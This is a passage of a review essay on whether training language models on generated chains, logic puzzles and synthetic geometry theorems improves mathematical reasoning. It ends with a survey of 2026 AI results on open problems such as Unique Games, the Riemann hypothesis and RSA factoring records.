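Motwani and colleagues also examined the AIME 2024 problems that the model solved only after training, representing each solution as a graph of operations. These problems had an average depth of 10.3 operations, compared with 6.75 for those the untrained model already solved. They were also narrower, with an average of 4.7 values to track at once instead of 8. One would expect this pattern from practice on chains, which are long but require remembering little at each step. However, the averages appear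 to come from only about three and four problems respectively, so they are weak evidence.

The gain was smaller for a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Motwani and colleagues trained on chains of competition problems instead of school problems. Its average accuracy on chains of one to four links rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, compared with 47.8% after ordinary training. On the longer school problems, it scored about 65% after either kind of training. Motwani and colleagues suggest that more training would improve the result, which is possible, but on tests that other people wrote, the clear advantage of chains over ordinary training has so far come from a 3-billion-parameter model.

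### Puzzles instead of arithmetic

Chained school problems still contain mathematics. Several studies have instead trained models on logic puzzles, which involve some of the reasoning used in mathematics but almost none of its content.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In a two-islander example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver a knight. Training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders raised the model's accuracy on eight-islander puzzles from 1% to 67%. Its score rose by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so the doubling on AIME has the same weakness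 as the one in *H1*.

In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built generators for 36 kinds of puzzle. They report that adding the puzzles to the training of a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking, improved its results on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. This is some evidence that the benefit isn't confined to small models. However, Maniparambil and colleagues point out that *Enigmata*'s training also included mathematics problems, so it is hard to say how much the puzzles contributed.

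Puzzle collections can also be unreliable. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reused Enigmata but dropped its crosswords because a program had filled them with made-up letters. For two other kinds of puzzle, the checker accepted only one stored solution, so training with it would penalise a model for finding a different correct one.

Generated puzzles are also rarely very hard. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) set the upper limit of difficulty for its 35 tasks at the highest level where DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could still solve at least some puzzles in ten attempts. This is sensible for training, but it excludes the levels where neither model could solve any.

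### A 7-billion-parameter model trained on four puzzles

Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether training on puzzles alone could increase the number of hard mathematics problems a model can solve at all. They started with OLMo3-7B, an open model that was already fairly capable at mathematics, and further trained it only on puzzles from a well-known free collection. In Bridges, for example, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the number of bridges shown on it.

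The original model solved none of the puzzles, so it first learned to imitate solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, had written and a program had confirmed. It then trained on more puzzles with reinforcement learning, which gave partial credit for a partly correct board. A second version of this stage added a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

The main test, OlymMATH-Hard, has 100 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (averaged over 32) and in at least one of 32 attempts.

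| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After imitation | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| With the bonus instead | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The pass@32 score on OlymMATH-Hard more than doubled, and this time the gain involves too many problems to blame on one or two. By Maniparambil and colleagues' count, the final model solved 29 problems that the original had failed and failed 5 that the original had solved. (That would be a gain of 24 points and not the 20 in the table, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.)

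It is less certain that the bonus helped. Of the 100 problems, 20 were solved by both the ordinary and bonus versions, 16 by only the bonus version, 9 by only the ordinary version, and 55 by neither. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would happen about 23% of the time.

The success rate of single attempts barely improved after the imitation stage. In 3,200 attempts each, the imitation model found 86 correct answers, the ordinary version 91 and the bonus version 104. The number of problems solved at least once rose proportionally much more, from 23 to 29 to 36, because the successes were spread over more problems. The bonus version succeeded in 24 of 512 attempts on the 16 problems that only it solved.

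### A teacher that knows mathematics

On AIME 2025, imitation provided nearly all the improvement in the table. On OlymMATH-Easy, the easier companion set, imitation raised pass@32 from 34% to 72%, and reinforcement learning then moved the score up or down by only a point.

Maniparambil and colleagues' model learned from puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, which complicates the claim that the gains came from puzzles. DeepSeek Reasoner is strong at mathematical reasoning, and its puzzle solutions contain habits that it may have formed while learning mathematics. The student model could have picked up those habits without seeing a mathematics problem. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that student models often inherit their teacher's biases and shortcuts. They could presumably inherit its better habits too.

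The change in the model's working supports this reading. On OlymMATH-Hard, the original model's solutions averaged 2.8 identifiable steps. After imitation they averaged 19.6, with far more checking. Perhaps long, careful solutions to almost any kind of problem would have taught the model to work this way. A useful control would have been another copy trained to imitate the same teacher on tasks that need no hard search, such as routine planning or comparing documents. If that copy had improved as much on AIME, the difficulty of the puzzles would have been irrelevant.

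The reinforcement learning results avoid part of this problem, because the rewards came from a program that checked puzzles. The rise in pass@32 from 23% to 29% or 36% is therefore better evidence about the puzzles, though it still depends on habits learned from the teacher. Reinforcement learning also accounts for the smaller part of the improvement on every set except OlymMATH-Hard.

### Longer calculations and less backtracking

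To see what each stage changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split the models' working into short passages and trained a small model to label them. The labels included planning, computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test) and backtracking (abandoning a line of work and going back). They then measured the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking in each solution.

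Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of this run on OlymMATH-Hard, from 3.2 to 6.6 passages. During the same stage, hypothesising fell by 70%, from 2.0 to 0.6 passages per solution, and backtracking fell by 80%, from 0.41 to 0.08. Both fell further on the training puzzles, by 95% to 98%.

Maniparambil and colleagues' explanation is that once the model can usually recognise the right approach to a puzzle, it gets more reward for carrying that approach through than for considering alternatives. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is often wrong, and a model that has stopped looking for alternatives will follow it to the end. After ordinary reinforcement learning, failed solutions did contain longer runs of following one approach than successful ones. OMEGA's model showed a similar loss on patterned matrices.

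The bonus was meant to prevent this. For each correct puzzle solution, the researchers measured how unlikely its 100 least likely tokens were under the imitation-stage model. Among correct solutions to the same puzzle, those with less likely tokens received a slightly higher reward. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypothesising returned to about 60% of its own earlier level.

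One published pair of solutions shows the difference well. The problem asks for the smallest value of

(2 + 5*y*)(3*x* + *z*)(*x* + 3*y*)(2*z* + 5) / *xyz*

for positive *x*, *y* and *z*. The ordinary version applied a standard inequality to each bracket and concluded that the value can't be less than 480. It then noticed that reaching 480 would require *z* to be both 18/5 and 5/2. It answered 480 anyway. The bonus version guessed that the three variables were equal, which gave 784, and then checked whether that could really be the minimum. When the check failed, it dropped the guess, used calculus to find where the minimum had to be, and reached the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

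This resembles Ohlsson's account of insight, in which a solver gets unstuck by giving up an unnecessary assumption. But the method that replaced the guess was textbook calculus, which the model had mentioned as an option at the start. In the other published success, about the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron, both versions did the same calculation correctly. The bonus version tried several coordinate systems before it applied the convention that the angle between two lines is the acute one.

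Backtracking also plays a smaller role in the statistics than in the examples. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, 3 of its 24 correct solutions contained a hypothesis and a backtrack close together, compared with 8 of its 488 failures. The pattern was about eight times as common in correct solutions, but 21 of the 24 didn't contain it. Some of those 21 may have come from trying a wider range of first approaches. Maniparambil and colleagues accept that their analysis can't establish the cause of each success.

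### When practice does not carry over

Other studies suggest that the type of artificial problem matters more than its length. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on generated logic problems and tested it on ordinary reasoning benchmarks, where it initially scored 49.39%. Training on problems that used only "if … then" statements raised the score to around 52%, after which further training didn't help. Training on problems that also used statements about "all" or "some" raised it to 60.05%. Among versions trained on reasoning chains of the same depth, the gain ranged from 0.5 points for the simplest logic to 8.1 points for the richest. If practice helped only by making models careful over many steps, long chains of simple "if … then" statements should have worked nearly as well.

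*MatheMagic* (2025) found a clearer failure. It changed the rules of arithmetic so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Models were good at applying a new rule when told what it was, but poor at inferring it from examples. Fine-tuning on such examples didn't fix this, because models memorised superficial patterns. Inferring a rule is closer to finding a new idea than applying one is. However, the test was partly unfair, because some sets of examples fitted more than one rule.

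Transfer from artificial to natural tasks is more common when both share an obvious operation. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models to combine facts about fictional worlds and found that they improved at combining real facts. The content didn't overlap, so memorisation can't explain the gain, but training and test both required the same operation.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compares two models trained on different artificial data. The model that was better at long mechanical work did better on MATH-500, while the model that was better at choosing a strategy to suit a problem's structure did better on five harder mathematics tests. The paper concludes that a preference for such strategies transfers, but that skilled execution in a particular field still needs practice in that field. These findings may seem to contradict the idea that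 careful execution is what transfers.

The disagreement is partly about what "execution" means. It can mean keeping track of an intermediate result, as in the chains of school problems, which is useful almost everywhere, or manipulating a trigonometric expression without mistakes, which is useful mainly in mathematics. Artificial practice could plausibly improve the general skill without improving the specialised one.

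### Better execution or new ideas

These experiments support two of the three kinds of resemblance to some extent. Training on constructed problems helped with natural ones, at least in fairly small models. The chains of school problems also suggest a shared cause of failure, since losing track of an earlier result can ruin a competition solution just as easily. Neither experiment was designed to test whether the two kinds of problem rank models in the same order.

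There is much less evidence that artificial practice taught models to find new ideas. The best candidate is the rise in pass@32 with the bonus, because the model solved more problems, sometimes by abandoning a bad approach. This improvement in search could also help with open problems, whose solutions may be unusual combinations of known techniques. But Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already had the mathematical knowledge, and they attribute the gains to better search and checking, not to new mathematical content. On OMEGA, the version with the bonus scored 6 points higher than the imitation model on larger instances and 2 points higher on problems that require a new strategy.

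## Machine-generated theorems and olympiad geometry

Olympiad geometry is the clearest case in which researchers mass-produced problems containing the step that people regard as inventive. Solving a hard geometry problem often requires adding a point that is not in its statement, such as a midpoint or the second intersection of two circles. The statement gives no hint about which point to add, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

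*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned to add points to geometry figures using only generated problems. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules of the form "if X, then Y" and solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios until it can derive nothing new, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. If that doesn't produce a proof, a small language model proposes a new point and the engine runs again.

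### Labelling the idea afterwards

Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine alone fails. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three matching pairs of sides, because AB = AC, BD = CD, and AD belongs to both. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

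To produce training examples like this one, the generator works in the opposite direction:

1. It draws a random figure. Here it might draw a triangle with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and some unrelated point E.
2. The engine derives every fact it can, including that AD is perpendicular to BC and that the angles at B and C are equal.
3. For each fact, the program traces back which parts of the figure the proof used. E drops out.
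4. It compares those parts with the ones needed to state the fact. "AD is perpendicular to BC" mentions D, so D stays in the problem. "The angles at B and C are equal" doesn't, so the program moves D out of the problem and into the proof.

In the resulting example, D looks like an inspired addition, although the generator drew it before the problem existed. The program also reruns the engine without the added points, to discard any the proof doesn't need.

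Even in this example, whether a proof needs an added point depends on the engine's rules. The theorem can be proved without one, because triangle ABC is congruent to its own mirror image ACB, but the engine didn't find that proof.

Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million different theorems from nearly a billion random starting figures. About 9 million of the theorems had proofs that used added points, meaning points not in the theorem's statement. None of the theorems was among the olympiad problems in their test. Only about 0.05% of the generated proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of a test problem, so this was easy-to-hard generalization if difficulty is measured by proof length. But the symbolic engine carried out the long chains of deduction, and the language model only had to choose which points to add.

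### What the training added

The test consisted of 30 problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 when GPT-4 proposed points to add and 18 when hand-written rules did. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9.

The language model trained on all 100 million theorems, then again on the 9 million with added points. AlphaGeometry solved 23 problems without the second stage and 21 without the first. The latter result suggests that a model chooses better points when it has learned what the engine can do with them. Both versions had still trained on theorems with added points, so the closest control is the engine alone, which solved 14.

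A later result makes the gain from 14 to 25 look much less impressive. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with random choice. Their program added points at random, ran a deduction engine, and started again if that failed, for up to 4,096 attempts per problem. It also solved 25 of the 30 problems. A version that preferred points with some special property, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle, solved 28. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because it assumed without proof that three points lay on a line.

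This resembles Task B in the invented example at the start. If one random attempt in a thousand adds useful points, at least one of 4,096 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time, and the engine detects success automatically. The hand-written rules that solved 18 problems were therefore too weak a baseline. Random choice also benefited from a better engine, as Duan and colleagues' was about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could handle two names for the same point.

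Wu's method, from the 1970s, needs no added points. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. In principle it can decide all 30 problems, though in practice the equations may become too large. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported a purely symbolic system based on the method that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. Adding the method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. So people may need an inventive step on these problems only because they want a short, readable proof. For an open research problem, there is usually no such mechanical method to fall back on.

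### Larger figures and more search

AlphaGeometry2 used the same kind of generator on a larger scale. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe about 300 million theorems, half of them with added points, from figures up to twice as large. The system solved 42 of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solved 27 and an average gold medallist 40.9. Part of the improvement came from extending the system's input language to cover 88% of IMO geometry, up from 66%. The system also solved 20 of a set of 30 drawn from the hardest problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but the contest had never used.

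The full system still relied heavily on search. The new engine solved 16 of the 50 problems by itself, and the full system solved another 26 by adding points to the diagram. The language models solved 2 of those 26 when they gave only their most likely answer, and 9 of the 26 when they gave 32 varied answers. The remaining 17 required a search in which each new point could build on earlier ones.

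Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts considered many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions superhumanly creative. In one problem, a triangle is divided into three smaller ones by joining its corners to the centre of its inscribed circle. The task is to prove that if the centres of the smaller triangles' inscribed circles form an equilateral triangle, the original triangle is equilateral too. The experts knew only solutions by calculation or contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 added a dozen points, most of them centres of circles that few people would think to draw, and finished by comparing angles and ratios. The proof is new to people, but a wide search would probably also find strange-looking points, so their strangeness is weak evidence of insight.

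TongGeometry, a rival system, is an unusual test of whether generated problems resemble natural ones, because competition organisers judged some of its problems. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used statistics from 196 human-written problems to guide a search that generated 6.7 billion problems that need added points. They submitted ten to real contests. One became the only geometry problem in a 2024 Beijing competition, and two reached the shortlist of an American one. Three successes out of ten is a good rate, but two strong young competitors had examined a batch of the output by hand before any problems were submitted. The result shows that a generator can produce natural-looking problems, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

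TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in the original IMO test but tended to fail when a problem needed several new points that depended on each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training examples become exponentially rarer as the number of linked constructions grows. AlphaGeometry's data had a similar gap, since its most complex generated proof ran to 247 steps but used only two added points. Random figures produce long deductions much more readily than they produce proofs that need several added points working together.

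### Generated problems of rising complexity

The best evidence that training on generated geometry problems helps, beyond what search can do, comes from InternGeometry. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built from a general language model with 32 billion parameters. InternGeometry works through a problem in up to 200 steps. At each step, it adds a point or proposes an intermediate statement for the engine to prove, then reads the result.

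The model first learned to imitate solutions to about 7,000 existing problems. It then trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on about 6,000 generated ones. The generator made each of these by drawing a figure and adding points to it. It kept a conclusion only if it concerned the original points and the engine could prove it with the added points but not without them. The difficulty parameter was the number of steps in the engine's proof. After each batch, the program raised the target number of steps if the model had earned a reward more than half the time, and lowered it otherwise.

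The target of one half has a mathematical justification. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average size of the training signal is proportional to 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 0.6 when *p* is 0.1, and 0.2 when *p* is 0.01.

InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems in at least one of 256 attempts. Zhao and colleagues also tried other ways of training, with the same amount of data and the same number of training steps:

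| Training after the imitation stage | IMO problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Hard generated problems only | 24 |
| Easy generated problems only | 29 |
| All difficulties, in no particular order | 38 |
| Rising difficulty | 44 |

Luck in adding points can't easily explain these differences, because every version had the same engine and model design. Practice with the tool probably explains some of the gain, but if it explained all of it, easy problems should have worked about as well as the full range. Hard problems alone barely helped because the model almost never earned a reward, as with the long chains of school problems. Most of the gain came from the full range of difficulty, and the order of the problems led to six more solved problems.

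The gains came partly from proposing intermediate statements, since a version that could add points but not propose such statements solved 35 problems. AlphaGeometry learned only from generated problems, but InternGeometry's base model also had general mathematical training and may have been trained on solutions to old IMO problems. However, InternGeometry also solved the much more recent geometry problem from IMO 2025.

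The small amount of data does not prove that rising difficulty made the training efficient, either. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on only 100,000 generated problems, without a comparable schedule of rising difficulty. Combined with a search over points to add to the diagram, it solved 22 of the original 30 problems. AlphaGeometry had solved 21 when its training data was cut to 20 million theorems. A model that already knows some mathematics seems to need far fewer examples.

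### Proof length and human difficulty

Zhao and colleagues justify their difficulty parameter by saying AlphaGeometry's results showed that problems with longer engine proofs are harder for humans. Trinh and colleagues, who reported those results, found a more limited relationship when they compared the length of each AlphaGeometry proof with contestants' average score on the problem, out of 7. The three solved problems with the lowest averages had exceptionally long proofs, but among the easier problems, with averages above 3.5, score and proof length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

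So the claim rests on three problems. The comparison also leaves out the problems AlphaGeometry failed to solve, since there was no proof to measure. Long proofs may be a sign of very hard problems, but these data give no evidence that a generator would make problems harder for people by turning 20-step problems into 40-step ones.

The training could still work, because the program adjusted proof length according to the model's success rather than human scores. This required only that problems with longer proofs be harder *for the model*, at least on average.

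Human difficulty ratings predict machine failure well. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. The table shows the share that each of three methods solved. The last two methods had 2,048 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry had a reduced search of roughly comparable effort.

| Human rating | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | Points with special properties |
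|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The 30 problems in the original test had an average rating of only 2.85, which helps explain why random points did so well on them. The sharp drop in their success on harder problems suggests that people find problems hard partly because the right points are rare, or because many are needed together. Proof length doesn't measure either of these. To imitate natural difficulty better, a generator could count the added points in each proof or test how often random points solve the problem, and either might be a better difficulty parameter than proof length.

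### What another field would need

Trinh and colleagues list four requirements for using their method in other fields: a formal version of the field's objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, an engine that derives consequences from them, and a procedure for tracing a result back to the premises it depends on.

For example, a program could start with the fact that (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> is never negative and multiply out to get *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> ≥ 2*ab*. Because (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> doesn't appear in the final inequality, the program could label it as the idea a solver has to find. A generator could produce the substitution *x* = *t* − 2/*t* in OMEGA's quintic in the same way, by starting with *t* and eliminating it.

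The first AlphaGeometry's language had nine basic kinds of statement, such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two angles are equal". A fixed set of points allows only a limited number of these statements, so the engine can derive all the ones that follow. In number theory or combinatorics, a program usually can't derive everything worth knowing about a starting configuration, so it can still generate theorems but will have trouble telling whether an added object was necessary.

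Even neighbouring parts of geometry are hard to add to a specialised geometry language. All six of InternGeometry's failures were problems that AlphaGeometry2's language couldn't express, mostly because they involved inequalities or an arbitrary number of points. Chervonyi and colleagues call adding such topics a substantial undertaking and list the many extra rules that inequalities would require. General proof languages have had gaps in geometry itself. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for the proof language Lean, left the geometry problem at IMO 2024 to AlphaGeometry2. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that Lean's library lacked so many geometric concepts that many such problems were impractical even to state.

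Researchers have also tried this approach outside geometry. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2021 prover by Firoiu and others that learned only from generated theorems, but its generator could not perform the inventive step of introducing new objects. In 2024, Wei, Sun and Wang proposed a method for algebraic inequalities that also uses no human proofs. Outside geometry, Trinh and colleagues gave only examples from four other areas of mathematics and a line-by-line comparison between a geometry proof and an inequality proof.

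A more basic limit is that an added point is a new object but not a new concept. The generator picks every point from a fixed list of constructions that people supplied, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections. In Boden's terms, it explores a space without changing the rules of that space. This limit matters less in geometry. AlphaGeometry2 failed on two IMO problems that people solve with techniques its engine lacked, such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out around a circle. InternGeometry solved both, one of them with ordinary angle-chasing and enough well-chosen points. When a research problem needs a definition that nobody has written down, tracing back through a generated proof can't reveal it, because the generator could never have put it in the figure.

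## Open problems that AI solved in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, some of which had been unsolved for decades. They did so without a fixed list of constructions like the one used in olympiad geometry. The solutions are therefore the most direct evidence available about what makes frontier problems hard, although experts are still trying to understand how the most important ones work.

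### A new code for unique games

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, and constraints that each link two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Suppose A, B and C can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting returns to 0 after 2:

- B = A + 1
- C = B + 1
- A = C + 2

Going around the loop once adds 4, which is one more than a full turn, so the three constraints can't all hold, though any two can. Checking whether *all* the constraints in a game can hold is easy, because choosing a value for A determines the others, and A has only three possible values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as roughly the claim that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

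OpenAI released a proof on October 6. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the exact theorem, which holds for any two small error rates. With both set at 1%, the theorem implies that a fast program can turn satisfiability formulas into unique games. At least 99% of a game's constraints can hold together if the formula has a solution, and at most 1% can if it has none. A fast way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too, which few experts believe is possible.

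Proving the conjecture thus means finding a suitable translation. Such translations usually replace each value with a long table of bits, called a code, which a checker can test by looking at very few entries. The best known, the long code, lists the answers to every yes-or-no question about the value. A variable with three possible values needs 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 entries, and one with 20 needs about a million. A noise test compares the answers to two questions that differ only slightly. The answers nearly always agree in a genuine code table but often disagree in many false ones.

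In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction, and that this was neither the long code nor the more compact short code. Researchers already knew the plan around the code, in which a code and a noise test support a translation. This is probably the clearest example of a missing idea among the 2026 results, and the missing idea was a code that nobody had defined.

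These were text messages from the night of the release, about a paper that Moshkovitz found impossible to read without AI help. Closer study may connect the code to earlier ones. Moshkovitz still thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist, in which case the strange code was sufficient but not necessary. People were also making progress. According to Quanta Magazine, three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

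### Old and new ideas in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more than that. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting the primes below *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of where the zeta function equals zero.

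On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, and written in the proof language Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of points of some kind by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at up to 1,000 points. If it has to be zero ten times over at each point, as (*x* − 3)<sup>10</sup> is at 3, there can be at most 100. The method uses derivatives to show that a polynomial is zero many times over, and whole numbers have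 no obvious equivalent of derivatives.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, one of which was already new, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for primes. This led to the idea of chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would play the role of one repeated zero. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge chose this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

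*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, attributes nearly all the difficulty to one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The bound comes from theta lifts and tools from several other parts of number theory. The guide describes the remaining steps, which turn the bound into a statement about the zeta function, as well understood.

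In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls this remark but considers the proof too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and likens Claude's approach to a very wide search. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used a program to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the other four proofs, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

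The map is weak evidence that the proof mostly connects existing areas. The program assigned steps to fields based on the names of files and results, and a proof this long is more likely to touch any given field. Counting fields also can't show whether anyone had made the same connection before.

Two attempts to explain the proof to people show why the question is still open. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide that reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Both therefore omit the hardest part, where any new idea would matter most. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the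 heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

### How Alpöge and Claude shared the work

Alpöge reports choosing the direction and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof relies on a theory of symmetric functions in which Alpöge claims little expertise, so Claude must have done more than fill in details that Alpöge already knew.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt in August gives this some support. Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. According to Anthropic, the attempt produced a different result about the zeta function as a by-product. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem this result addressed had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Claude apparently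 found a new idea, but not the ones needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

But Alpöge's guidance was not the only thing that changed between August and November. The timeline that Mowshowitz describes runs from October 6 to November 16, and it starts with an argument in OpenAI's release that is related to Stepanov's. The starting point therefore came from a rival company's AI. Nobody has tested the same model with that argument but without a mathematician's guidance.

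### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The first version of the proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein reports that the rewrite has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, and that the compact edition passed the same kinds of checks as the first version.

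The compact edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof came five days after the original and is about 220 times shorter. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. The problem was equally hard in every edition, so much of the original length must have come from the way Claude wrote the proof down. InternGeometry's generator uses proof length as its difficulty parameter, but it at least measures every problem with the same engine. Proof length is a very poor measure of difficulty across different provers and fields.

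Even the shortest possible proof would not show how hard it was to find. Sernau's team had a complete, correct proof to simplify, but Alpöge and Claude didn't know when they started whether their approach would work.

### Larger numbers to factor

Some frontier problems are larger versions of solved ones. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A program makes an RSA challenge number by multiplying two random primes, and the length of the product sets the difficulty. This difficulty is artificial, but factoring a challenge number longer than the current record is also a frontier problem.

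*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on September 19. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, which took skilled engineering but no new factoring method.

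The best known method for numbers this large is the number field sieve. The work it needs for a number *N* grows roughly in line with

e<sup>1.923 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup></sup>

By this formula, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and an 896-bit number about 6.7 times as much. A 1,024-bit number, a size that some older systems still use, would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could break 1,024-bit keys.

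With the factoring formula, researchers can predict fairly well how far more computing power will take them. Before October, they could not have used any formula to predict how much computing power it would take to produce the code in the Unique Games proof. There is therefore a good case for extrapolating from smaller generated problems to unsolved ones in factoring, but almost none for unique games.

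### Sorting a few of the October results

Aaronson counts 372 results in OpenAI's October release and comments on about a dozen. Williams gives the total as 706, probably because that figure counts papers, and one result often has several. The table sorts seven of the results. Its middle column summarises Moshkovitz's remarks on the first row and Aaronson's on the others, and the last column is an inference from those remarks.

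| Result | Expert's remark | Likely main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Uses a completely new code | A missing construction |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps | Completely different approach from the one behind the earlier 2.373 | A missing approach |
| Carrying out any quantum operation quickly with the right external helper | The opposite of what most experts expected | A mistaken expectation |
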